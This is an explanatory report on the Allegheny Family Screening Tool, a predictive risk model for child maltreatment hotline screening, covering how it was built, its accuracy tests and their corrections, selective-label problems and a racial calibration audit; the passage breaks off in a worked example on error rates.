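# Predictive risk models in child maltreatment screening: accuracy, racial fairness and the rules for their use

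## How a report becomes an investigation, and what a risk model adds

Child protection agencies in the United States run hotlines that take reports of suspected abuse and neglect, and they decide which reports to investigate. Each report is called a referral, and one referral can concern several children. Some agencies now show the hotline worker a number from a predictive risk model along with the caller's account. A predictive risk model is a statistical model that estimates the chance of a future event from records the agency already holds. Most of these models estimate the chance of placement, the removal of a child from home into foster care, within two years of the call. The best-studied is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), used since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

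Much of the later argument about the AFST goes back to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). It examines how well the model predicted placement, whether a more flexible model would do better, whether a given score meant the same thing for a Black child as for a White child, and whether hotline staff acted on the scores at all. It also considers how to check predictions about families that nobody had investigated. Alexandra Chouldechova was at Carnegie Mellon University and Emily Putnam-Hornstein at the University of Southern California. The other three, Diana Benavides-Prado, Oleksandr Fialko and Rhema Vaithianathan, were at Auckland University of Technology. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had proposed similar models for child protection in 2013. A consortium from four universities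 won the county's contract in 2014, and the five researchers describe developing, testing and deploying the model as their own work. The paper is therefore an evaluation by the tool's makers, though a fairly candid one, since it reports two errors in the accuracy estimates for the first version.

### From the call to the courtroom

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving hungry and says nobody was home last night. Professionals who meet children through their work, such as teachers, made 70.9 percent of reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's annual federal report, *Child Maltreatment 2023*.

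The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the next steps in a 2024 review of research on its own tool. The screener, the hotline worker who handles the call, checks the teacher's information against official records and adds the other people in the household. The screener can look everyone up in the county's data warehouse, which joins child protection records to those of mental health, addiction and homelessness services. The screener then rates the child's risk and immediate safety, each from 1 to 3, and runs the AFST only after entering both ratings. The AFST returns a risk score from 1 to 20.

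The screener recommends whether to screen a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one, perhaps with information for the family about other services. A supervisor approves the decision. In limited cases staff make a preliminary visit first. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that agencies often make them without having visited or spoken to the family.

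If the teacher's referral goes forward, an investigator meets the family and learns things the teacher could not have known. The agency then decides whether to open a case, which brings the family into its services. Removing the child requires a judge's order. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the risk score. The county withholds it because an ethical review it commissioned before launch warned that people who know a family's score may look for evidence to confirm it.

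Pennsylvania law sorts referrals into two classes. The county must investigate every referral in the more serious class, Child Protective Services (CPS), which this account will call abuse referrals. It may dismiss referrals in the other class, General Protective Services (GPS), which covers less serious neglect. The teacher's call would probably be one of these neglect referrals. The AFST can affect only neglect referrals, which made up about four in five of the state's referrals in 2024 (176,496, compared with 41,070 abuse referrals).

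### How many children this reaches

Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog commentary on the federal report of the same name, gives the national figures for fiscal 2024. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, and screened in 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. They identified 532,228 children as victims of abuse or neglect. The totals are imprecise because a few states cannot supply complete counts of the referrals they screen out. Pennsylvania is one of them, and its neglect referrals are not included in the federal data.

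Annual counts also don't show how common investigations are over a whole childhood. Kim, Wildeman and colleagues, in *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, used data from 2003 to 2014 to estimate that 37.4 percent of children would face an investigation by age 18 if the rates at each age held steady. The estimate was 53.0 percent for Black children and 10.2 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander children. The overall figure has since fallen to 32.2 percent, according to Duke SSRI's *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023* (2026), in a decline that began before the COVID-19 pandemic.

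Foster care placement is much rarer, and the racial gap is wider. Doyle, Emanuel and Eyzaguirre (2026), in *Cumulative risks of foster care placement for U.S. children*, followed the cohorts born from 2000 to 2002 to adulthood and found that 5.0 percent had entered foster care. The figure was 12.0 percent for Native American children, 10.0 percent for Black children, 4.7 percent for Hispanic children, 3.9 percent for White children and 1.6 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander children. The risk also varied by state, from 2.5 percent in Virginia to 10.9 percent in West Virginia.

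### Two ways to be wrong

A screener can send an investigator to a family that did not need one, which burdens the family and uses staff time that another child may need. An investigation can also lead to a child being placed in foster care. Doyle and colleagues cite research in which foster care improved some children's lives and harmed others', depending on the setting.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In 2024 agencies confirmed maltreatment for only 15.8 percent of the children they looked into, but the remaining cases can't all be counted as mistakes. About 14 percent of the children were on a track called alternative response, in which the agency offers help and makes no finding either way. Another 12 percent or so were not the subject of an allegation, and many of them were probably siblings of a child who was. Child Welfare Monitor also cites several studies in which unconfirmed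 hotline reports predicted later reports almost as well as confirmed ones did. Hyunil Kim made a related argument in *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*, from the news service of his university, WashU. He said the share of children who face an investigation is close to the 30 to 40 percent of people who describe childhood maltreatment in surveys. However, the similar percentages do not show that the children investigated are the same ones who were maltreated.

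The opposite mistake is to close a referral about a child who is in danger, and at worst the child dies. The National Criminal Justice Training Center's *National Child Abuse Prevention Month* (2026) reports a federal estimate of 1,770 deaths from abuse and neglect in 2024, whether or not anyone had called a hotline. When Allegheny County reviewed its critical incidents, it found many in which staff had screened out repeated calls about the same child. Each decision was defensible on its own, but the pattern was visible only in the full history, which nobody had put together when any of the calls came in.

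Before the AFST, the county screened out 52 percent of referrals, and 53 percent of the children it screened out were referred again within two years. A second referral doesn't prove that the first should have been investigated, because people call hotlines for many reasons, and the second call may not merit an investigation any more than the first did. No one knows what an investigator would have found in those homes.

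An agency can always reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If it investigates more families, it will miss fewer children but also investigate more families unnecessarily. To reduce both mistakes at once, it has to get better at distinguishing referrals that need investigation from those that don't, which is the case for giving screeners some kind of aid.

### Judgment and checklists

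Until 2016, Allegheny's screeners had no decision aid. They had to review the relevant records before deciding, but reading the full history of everybody named on a call could take hours. Chouldechova and colleagues say this led to inconsistent decisions. A father's recent involvement with the criminal courts might decide one case and go unnoticed in the next. They also suspect that screeners rely on whatever is easy to see, such as a neighborhood's crime rate, and that a recent child death in an unrelated case makes everyone more cautious for a while. The county reports that its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the score the model would have given. If so, the figures show how often screeners' decisions conflicted with the model's scores, but not whether the model was right.

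The psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with statistical formulas in 1954 and concluded that the formulas usually predict better. Decades of later studies have largely upheld his conclusion, which gives a general reason to expect the model to predict more accurately than human judgment. Those studies concern accuracy and don't show whether placement is the right outcome to predict.

Most agencies that wanted more structure chose a checklist. A worker gathers the facts and answers a fixed set of questions about the family, and the form converts the answers into a level of risk. The best known is Structured Decision Making, and about two thirds of states use some version of it. Checklists ask the same questions about every family, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that a form short enough to complete quickly leaves things out, some items call for a subjective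 opinion, and workers make errors in filling it in. It also says that almost none of these forms have been tested on local cases. The department is defending its own alternative, but in a California study a model identified future placements better than the state's checklist did.

### What the model does differently

A predictive risk model takes its inputs from databases instead of a worker's answers. For each person on the referral, the AFST's developers could draw on some 800 variables, covering earlier referrals and placements, public benefits, county jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health care. The variables do not include the allegation, so the score does not change if the teacher adds that the child is alone in the house right now. The developers' main reason for keeping a person in charge of the decision is that the model may pick up a long history of trouble and miss an emergency.

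The developers used county records from 2010 to 2014 to set how much weight the model gives each variable in predicting placement. The same weights apply to every family, which deals with the inconsistency. But if earlier callers, investigators or judges treated some families more harshly than others, the model can reproduce that pattern.

The score is also available during screening, when the agency knows least, and the screener does not have to gather extra facts to get it.

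A family that uses public clinics and benefits has many records in county databases, while a family with private insurance and savings has very few. The first family may score higher partly because the county has more information about it. Critics often raise this problem with relying on records, and the developers acknowledge it.

### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical example, an agency screens in referrals for 100 children. The model flags 24 of them as high risk, and 10 of the 100 enter foster care over the next two years.

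| | Entered foster care | Stayed home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of children later placed whom the model flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of children not later placed whom it flagged, here 18 of 90, or 20 percent. Precision is the share of flagged children who were later placed, here 6 of 24, or 25 percent. So a model can flag most of the children who will enter care, even though three quarters of those it flags will not. Some of the 18 flagged children who were not placed may still have needed an investigation. The overall percentage of correct predictions is not much use, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 90 children in 100.

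Precision also depends on how common placement is. Suppose only 5 of the 100 children enter care, and the model still flags 60 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. It now flags 3 children who will enter care and 19 who will not, so precision drops to about 14 percent, even though the model distinguishes the two groups as well as before.

All three numbers change with the cutoff for a flag. With a lower cutoff, the model flags more of the 10 children who entered care but also more of the 90 who did not. To compare models without fixing a cutoff, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pairing each of the 10 with each of the 90 makes 900 pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the child who entered care had the higher score, with ties counting half. A count of 693 gives an AUC of 0.77. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Calculating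 the AUC requires every child's score, which the table doesn't include, and the AUC doesn't show where a county should set the cutoff.

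## Predicting foster-care entry in Allegheny County: the model and its accuracy

The developers of the AFST began with 76,964 records of children named in referrals to Allegheny County between April 2010 and mid-2014. Each record covers one child on one referral, so a call about three siblings produces three records. Chouldechova and colleagues counted 36,840 referrals and 47,305 children in the data. Staff had screened in 46,503 of the records, about 60 percent, and the developers used these to fit and test the model that predicts placement.

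The developers chose these dates because the county's case system goes back to September 2008, and they wanted 18 months of history before each referral and two years of follow-up after it. They explain the method in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), an Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection that includes their original 2017 report. They added census poverty figures for the ZIP code to each person's county records and counted events over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. Often they recorded both whether something had ever happened and how much of it there had been, such as whether a person had ever stayed in the county jail and for how many days. Repeating this for the child, the other children, the parents and the alleged perpetrator produced about 800 variables from a handful of databases.

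### Why the model predicts placement

The developers trained the model to predict foster-care placement, which was common enough to model: about 13 percent of screened-in children entered foster care within two years. Ideally, a screener would know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency closes the referral, but estimating that would require a large set of referrals after which the agency never intervened, and no such set exists. Deaths and near-deaths are the least ambiguous outcome, but only 21 children in the county's data died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral, too few to train a model. Staff had screened out 10 of the 21. Confirmed maltreatment was also unsuitable, because the term has no very meaningful definition for neglect referrals in Pennsylvania.

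Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for using foster-care placement as the outcome to predict. Placement is directly observable, and they consider it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. The developers also tried to check the proxy claim against hospital records. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model's training data record removals from home, not harm itself.

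The other reason is that screening staff do not decide on placements. If the model predicted something the screeners controlled, a high score could lead them to cause that outcome, and the model would look accurate even if it wasn't. Predicting placement reduces that danger because a judge has to order the removal and the investigator never sees the score.

But the screeners still have a good deal of influence over who enters foster care. A referral they close cannot lead to a placement, at least until somebody calls again. Suppose an investigation would be equally likely to end in placement for two families, and the model gives one a 19 and the other a 5. If staff investigate only the family with the 19, only that family can have a placement on record. The developers avoid the simplest form of this problem by leaving uninvestigated referrals out of the training data, so a retrained model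 would not count the other family as safe. However, an investigation also creates records. The model's variables include findings, services and earlier placements, so today's screening decision can change the family's score the next time someone calls. The developers claim only to have reduced the risk of a feedback loop, which seems about right.

The first AFST had a companion model that estimated the chance of another referral within two years if staff closed the current one. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the call. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for version 2, gives an example in which an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees a 15.

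The re-referral model predicted repeat calls, but a single issue, such as a custody dispute, can produce a long run of them. When the county reviewed how the model had scored actual cases, it found the scores were a poor guide to which ones needed an investigation, and county leaders never supported the model. Screeners also came to see high scores as less and less meaningful. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores from both models with children's hospital visits for injuries and found that the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores. They also say that a model of future referrals over-represents Black children.

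The re-referral model also had a statistical problem. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected maltreatment, and referrals rose. A model trained on earlier calls could not account for the increase. The developers expected the change to affect the placement model less. When they tested both models on referrals from 2014, for which follow-up continued after the change, only the re-referral model did noticeably worse. The county dropped the re-referral model in version 2.

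### From 800 variables to a score

The placement model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, −2 gives about 12 percent and −3 about 5 percent. (The 2017 report calls the model a probit, which uses a slightly different curve for the last step and usually ranks people in almost the same order.)

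The developers chose variables by their t-ratios. A t-ratio is a variable's estimated weight divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. When the t-ratio is close to zero, there is little reason to think the variable adds anything to the others. The developers fitted the model to all 76,964 records, adding the variables in blocks, and dropped those with a t-ratio below 1.6. They then drew 50 random samples of 30 percent of the records, refitted the model on each and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2. They describe both cutoffs as rather arbitrary.

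Seventy-one variables remained in the model. The developers warn against treating them as causes, or even as the strongest predictors, because a variable may have been dropped only because it was closely related to one that stayed. They tried the model with and without race, found that including it barely improved accuracy, and left it out.

Finally, they sorted the estimated probabilities and divided the list into 20 equal groups. Children in the highest 5 percent score 20, those in the next 5 percent score 19, and so on. The score is therefore a rank, so equal steps in score don't mean equal steps in risk. Most children have a low estimated probability, so the lower groups each cover a narrow range of probabilities, while the top groups cover a wide one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that two children who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a child who scores 6 and one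 who scores 10. They also concede that the choice of a 20-point scale "was not a principled decision".

Each score covers 5 percent of children's records, but the screener sees only the highest score on a call. A call about several children has several chances of a high score, so high scores are more common among referrals than among children. In the first version, a placement score of 18 or more triggered the screen-in default. Those top three scores cover 15 percent of children's records, but when version 2 used the same cutoff for any referral with a child aged 16 or under, the default applied to 24 percent of referrals.

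### Two mistakes in the first accuracy test

A model can fit the records used to build it well and still do badly on new ones, so developers normally test it on records they have held back. The AFST's developers held back a random 30 percent and reported an AUC of 0.76 on them for the version without race. In 2018 they disclosed two mistakes in the test, both of which had made the model look better than it was.

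One was in how they divided the data. They assigned each record to the training or test set at random, without regard to which records belonged together. The same child could appear in both sets on different referrals, and two siblings on the same referral could end up in different sets. Siblings share parents, a household and much of their recorded history, and when one enters foster care the other often does too. A model trained on one sibling's outcome can therefore predict the other's more easily than it could predict the outcome for a child from a new family. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the split siblings the main source of the inflated figures. Vaithianathan and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the original split kept each child's records together and separated only siblings.

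The other mistake came earlier, in choosing the variables. The developers calculated the t-ratios on the full data before setting aside the test records, so those records influenced which 71 variables they picked. If all 800 candidates were pure noise, about 40 would still pass the conventional cutoff for a t-ratio, roughly 2 in either direction. Variables that pass by luck in the full data will tend to look useful in any part of it, including the test set, but not on next year's calls.

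The effect may have been much larger for more flexible models. In early 2017 the developers tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees, and got an AUC of 0.88. They reported that it flagged 77 percent of the children who later entered care, compared with 58 percent for the regression, and recommended adding its flag to the tool. On the corrected test, the random forest's AUC was 0.77 and it flagged 58 percent of those children. The drop is most likely because a forest with some 730 variables can come close to memorizing individual families, which raises its score when their other children are in the test set, but the developers did not separate the causes.

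They corrected the test by splitting the data again so that no child or referral appeared in both the training set (32,086 records) and the test set (14,417 records). They also reselected the variables using only the training records. The resulting model is a close copy of the AFST, and the accuracy figures below are for that copy. The model that screeners were using did not change, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that finding the mistakes sooner would not have changed whether or how the county deployed it.

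### How accurate the model is

The corrected results, with the cutoff set to flag the top 25 percent of records (scores of 16 and higher), are these:

| Model | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all variables | 0.70 | 49% | 21% |
| Copy of the AFST | 0.74 | 54% | 20% |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 57% | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 58% | 20% |
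| XGBoost | 0.80 | 61% | 19% |

The regression with all 800 variables did worse than the one with a selected few, as usually happens when a model has so many weights that it fits chance patterns in the training data. A support vector machine fits a boundary, which can be curved, between the children who entered care and those who did not. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Both can capture combinations of variables that a weighted sum misses, for example a jail record that matters only when there is an infant in the home.

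The models differ modestly in the number of children they classify correctly. In a group of 1,000 screened-in children, 130 of whom enter foster care within two years, XGBoost, the best model, flags about 79 of the 130 and misses about 51. It also flags about 165 of the 870 who stay home. About a third of the roughly 245 flagged children enter care, compared with 7 percent of the others. Picking 245 children at random would find about 32 of the 130. The copy of the AFST finds about 70 and flags about 174 who stay home, so XGBoost finds nine more children who enter care and flags nine fewer who don't.

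A county could also use a simple rule instead of a model, and the developers tested several. One rule flagged any referral naming someone who had been the subject of at least two other referrals in the past year. It flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to a placement within two years. Among the same number of referrals ranked highest by the model, 27 percent did. This comparison predates the corrections, so the true gap is probably smaller. It is unlikely to disappear, because the corrections lowered the regression's AUC by only about 0.02.

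The developers also compared the model with published results for the Structured Decision Making checklist in California. Children in the model's top 7 percent entered care about 23 times as often as those in its lowest quarter, and the ratio for the checklist was 9. This evidence is weaker because the two sets of families lived in different states, the California researchers followed theirs for only 18 months, and the developers used the flawed test set to calculate the model's ratio.

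All of these figures concern children whom the agency investigated, and the AFST exists to help decide whom to investigate.

### The children nobody investigated

Staff had screened out the other 30,461 records, about 40 percent of the total. The data don't show what an investigation would have led to for those children. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determined which cases have an outcome, or label, to learn from.

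The missing cases matter more because staff chose which referrals to close largely by what the caller said, not at random. Two families might have identical histories in the county's databases, but one caller describes bruises and the other a filthy kitchen, and the screener investigates only the report of bruises. The first AFST did not use the allegation, so it would give both families the same estimate of placement risk. Because that estimate is based on investigated cases like the one with bruises, it may be much too high for the family with the filthy kitchen, and a test on investigated children cannot reveal the error.

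Economists studying bail have addressed a similar problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, so economists can use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this method doesn't work in Allegheny County because the screeners and supervisors work in the same office, and their decisions are too closely linked to treat as independent.

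The developers could check the model on screened-out children who were soon the subject of another call that staff screened in, because the outcome of an investigation exists for them. Chouldechova and colleagues report that the model continued to perform well in preliminary analyses of these children, but they give no figures and say that much more work is needed. The check leaves out children who were never referred again. Those it includes probably resemble the investigated children more than the average screened-out child does, because their second referral worried a screener more than the first.

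Children are less likely to enter foster care after a screen-out than after a screen-in. This may be because screeners closed the right referrals, or because some of the screened-out children were in danger and no one went to look. About 5 percent of screened-out children entered foster care within two years, presumably after a later call, compared with 13 percent of those screened in. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found a similar ratio before the county had the tool, when removals within 180 days were about a third as common after a screen-out as after a screen-in. From October 2019 to March 2021, with a later version in use, fewer than 1 percent of screen-outs were followed by removal within 180 days, but the pandemic disrupted reporting for much of that period.

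### Estimating what happens without an investigation

Even with more complete records, the AFST would still estimate a child's chance of entering foster care *if the agency investigates*. A screener deciding whether to close a referral may be more interested in what will happen if the agency doesn't. The two can differ when an investigation helps, for instance by getting a parent into drug treatment.

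In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler, Chouldechova and a colleague (2019) studied this question with data from more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened under a decision the agency did not take. Because placement requires an investigation, they could not use it as the outcome. They instead predicted whether there would be another referral within six months, which can happen whatever the screener decides. The county had already rejected much the same outcome as a poor measure of danger.

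The ordinary model, a random forest, was trained on all the calls and did not account for whether staff had investigated. The counterfactual model, also a random forest, was trained only on calls that staff had screened out, so it estimated the chance of another referral when nobody investigates. Suppose investigations greatly reduce repeat referrals for a certain kind of family, and staff nearly always investigate such families. The data will contain few repeat referrals for them, so the ordinary model will rate them as low risk. If screeners then rely on it and close the referrals, the families lose the help that kept their repeat referrals low.

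To compare the models fairly, the researchers needed to know how each would do on all calls if staff had screened out every one. Testing on the screened-out calls alone won't do, since they differ from the rest. Coston and colleagues used a technique called doubly robust estimation, which gives every call an estimated outcome:

*s* + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − *π*)] × (*Y* − *s*)

Here *s* is the counterfactual model's predicted chance of another referral if staff screen out this call, and *π* is the estimated chance that staff would investigate a call of this kind. *T* is 1 if they investigated and 0 if they did not, and *Y* is 1 if another referral came and 0 otherwise. For an investigated call, the second term is zero, so the estimate is *s*. For a screened-out call, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar calls that staff investigated.

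In a made-up example of the correction, staff investigate half of 1,000 similar calls, so *π* is 0.5. The model predicts a 30 percent chance of another referral, but the true chance without an investigation is 40 percent. The 500 investigated calls count as 0.3 each, or 150 in total. Of the 500 screened-out calls, 200 lead to another referral and count as 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7 each, making 340. The other 300 count as 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.3 each, making −90. The total is 400 out of 1,000, which is the true 40 percent even though the prediction was wrong. The method is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, the average is right if either the predictions or the estimated chances of investigation are right. Coston and colleagues use these estimates in place of the missing outcomes to calculate measures such as true positive rates and precision.

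Which model looked better depended on the test. The ordinary model looked better under the usual test, which compares predictions with what actually happened. The two models performed equally on screened-out calls alone. With the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model ranked the calls better and its probabilities were close to the estimated rates, while the ordinary model underestimated the risk.

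Because the true counterfactual outcomes can't be observed, the researchers compared the models' predictions with caseworkers' later decisions. If caseworkers judge risk reasonably well, the children they placed in foster care should have the highest predicted risk and the screened-out children the lowest. The counterfactual model's predictions followed that order, but the ordinary model put more high-risk cases among the screened-out calls than in any other group. If half of all calls were screened in, as in the county's actual practice, the counterfactual model would have screened in 73 percent of the cases that ended in placement, and the ordinary model a little over 50 percent. Neither model was trained to predict placement. On that task, the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62 and the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

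The experiment shows that a standard accuracy test on this county's data can favor the worse of two models. It does not measure the accuracy of the AFST. The AFST's placement model is trained only on investigated cases, while the ordinary model in this experiment mixed investigated and uninvestigated children, so the AUC of 0.62 is not comparable with the 0.74 for the copy.

The method also assumes that the data contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome, which Coston and colleagues admit nobody can test. They think the assumption may be reasonable here because their data, unlike the first AFST's, included the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. But a screener hears things that the data don't record, such as a caller's fear or a child crying in the background. If screeners usually send such calls for investigation, the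 screened-out calls with the same recorded data will be the milder ones, and the counterfactual model will underestimate the danger of screening out the more alarming calls.

### Later versions

The county replaced the first model in late 2018. Version 2 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the model's weights. A variable gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The fitting procedure therefore selects the variables, a step done by hand with t-ratio cutoffs in the first model. It kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables.

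Vaithianathan and colleagues again used referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, but this time kept all the children on a referral together when they divided the data. LASSO had an AUC of 0.76, about the same as the random forest and XGBoost, while ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.64. It's hard to say why XGBoost lost its lead from the year before, because the variables and the way of dividing the data had both changed. With no accuracy to gain from the tree-based models, the developers chose LASSO largely because a list of weights is much easier to install, check and debug than hundreds of linked trees. Before deciding, they also compared how the models performed for Black and non-Black children.

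At the cutoff for the screen-in default, version 2 flagged 24 percent of the referrals in the test set, including 54 percent of those that led to a placement. Precision, the share of flagged referrals that led to a placement, was 48 percent in the developers' table but about 43 percent in their text. Both figures are well above the roughly one-third in the example of 1,000 children, mainly because the developers here counted a flagged referral as correct if *any* child on it entered foster care.

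Version 2 also added birth records and the type of allegation as inputs. The developers included the allegation type partly because screeners found it odd that the first version ignored the information they relied on most. The teacher's report that a child was home alone could now affect the score. The developers removed the public benefits data and most of the behavioral health variables, because those records had changed over time and no longer matched the ones used in training. Some markers of poverty remained, including whether Medicaid had paid for the child's birth. Version 2 also added a default recommendation to screen out a referral when every score was 10 or lower and all the children were at least 12, which covered only 4 percent of referrals. By 2024 the county had extended this default to scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven, according to the Allegheny County Department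 of Human Services.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the county updated the LASSO model in January 2019 after a change in the available data, and had version 3 in place by July of that year. Version 3 still predicts court-ordered removal within two years of a screen-in, and it was the latest version when they wrote. They also calculated version 3 scores for referrals since 2013 and found that these correlated strongly with the scores from both earlier versions, so a family that ranked high under one model would usually have ranked high under the others.

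## The 2018 audit for racial bias

When the AFST went into use in 2016, Allegheny County asked Chouldechova, a statistician, to check whether it discriminated against particular groups. She started analysing the county's data early in 2017 and found that the model had some "pretty undesirable properties", as Courtland reported in *The bias detectives* (2018), a feature in *Nature*. Her paper with the tool's developers gives the full results.

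In the audit, Chouldechova and colleagues mainly asked whether a given score means the same thing for children of different races. They tested their copy of the AFST and the random forest, then a leading candidate to replace it, on the 14,417 records of screened-in children that they had held back from training. All the referrals dated from before the county had the tool, so the audit covers the scores but not what screeners did with them.

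The question came from earlier studies of screening without a model, which found that agencies were more likely to investigate Black children than White children, even when the Black children were at lower risk. Chouldechova and colleagues give two likely explanations. Staff may investigate Black families at a lower level of risk, or they may overestimate the risk to Black children. A score makes it easy to apply the same cutoff to everyone, which addresses the first problem. But if the model overestimates risk for one group, that error will affect every decision based on the cutoff.

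### What a score of 20 meant

A model is calibrated by race if children with the same score enter foster care at the same rate whatever their race. As a formula:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*), for every score *s* and every group *g*

Here *Y* is 1 if the child entered foster care within two years and 0 otherwise, *S* is the score, and *G* is the child's recorded race. The left side is the placement rate among children of one race with a given score, and the right side is the rate among all children with that score.

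The copy of the AFST failed this test at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20, about 50 percent of the Black children and about 30 percent of the White children entered foster care. A White child with a score of 20 had roughly the same chance of placement as a Black child with a score of 18.

The score therefore overstated White children's risk relative to Black children's, the opposite of what many people would expect from a biased model. Suppose 50 Black children and 50 White children score 20, and 25 of the Black children and 15 of the White children enter care. A screener who takes a 20 to mean the overall 40 percent chance of placement will overestimate the White children's risk by 10 percentage points and underestimate the Black children's by the same amount. With a single cutoff near the top of the scale, the county would flag White families at a lower risk of placement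 than Black families. Correcting the error would raise Black children's scores relative to White children's and put more Black families over the cutoff.

The gap of 20 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. With 14,417 records and 20 scores, roughly 720 children should have each score, and the gap is several times what random variation would produce in groups of that size, even allowing for siblings with the same outcome.

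Calibration was also poor for scores of 1 to 5. The random forest was much better calibrated for these scores but was still miscalibrated for high ones. Chouldechova and colleagues did not know why, and Courtland reported that the reasons were still unclear in mid-2018. The AFST's weighted sum may be too simple to fit both groups' records well, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a random forest can fit far more complicated patterns and had the same problem with high scores.

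The researchers ran similar checks by sex and by poverty status and found no strong sign of bias in either.

Calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness, but it is often the only fairness test people apply to a model like this, because a tool that advises a screener should give advice that means the same thing each time. A model could ignore family histories and give every child the average placement rate of their neighborhood. It would be perfectly calibrated by race if Black and White children in the same neighborhood entered care at the same rate. But it would also flag every referred family in the highest-risk neighborhood, including those with nothing on record. If most of the county's Black families lived there, they would bear most of the unnecessary investigations. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate scores in this general way, keeping them calibrated while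 greatly widening the gap in outcomes.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

The audit also compared the models' errors across racial groups. The copy of the AFST ranked children about equally well within each of the main groups, including Black, White and mixed-race children. The only exception was children whose race the county had recorded as unknown.

The error rates at a fixed cutoff were much less even. Chouldechova and colleagues used the cutoff of 16, which the county planned to adopt for the screen-in default, and found that both the false positive rate and the share of placed children the model missed differed considerably between groups. The false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children. According to Courtland, the gaps were much larger than Chouldechova had expected.

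Chouldechova and colleagues caution against concluding from this that the county investigates mixed-race families too much compared with White families, because placement isn't the only reason to investigate. An investigator might find a parent with untreated depression and no food in the house, arrange help, and leave the children at home. The audit counts a high score for that family as a false positive, although most people would say the visit was justified. This is a fair point about any single family, but it would explain why false positives were more common among mixed-race families only if those families were more likely than others to need a visit that doesn't end in placement. The audit had no data on whether they were.

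### Why equal error rates conflict with equal meaning

Part of the difference in error rates may be unavoidable. Chouldechova had studied the problem shortly before the audit, using COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their chance of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that these statements could both be true, and that when the groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally accurate for both will generally have different error rates.

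The argument needs only the definitions of the error rates, applied here to foster care. Take a group of *N* children with a placement rate of *p*. The number who enter care is *pN*, and the model flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR), so the number of correct flags is TPR × *pN*. If PPV stands for precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of incorrect flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* children who stayed home gives the false positive rate (FPR):

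FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two terms are equal. The first term depends only on the placement rate, so the group with the higher placement rate must have the higher false positive rate.

In an invented example, the model has a precision of 35 percent and a true positive rate of 58 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 investigated children.

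| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entered foster care | 150 | 100 |
| Entered care and flagged | 87 | 58 |
| Stayed home | 850 | 900 |
| Stayed home but flagged | 162 | 108 |
| False positive rate | 19% | 12% |

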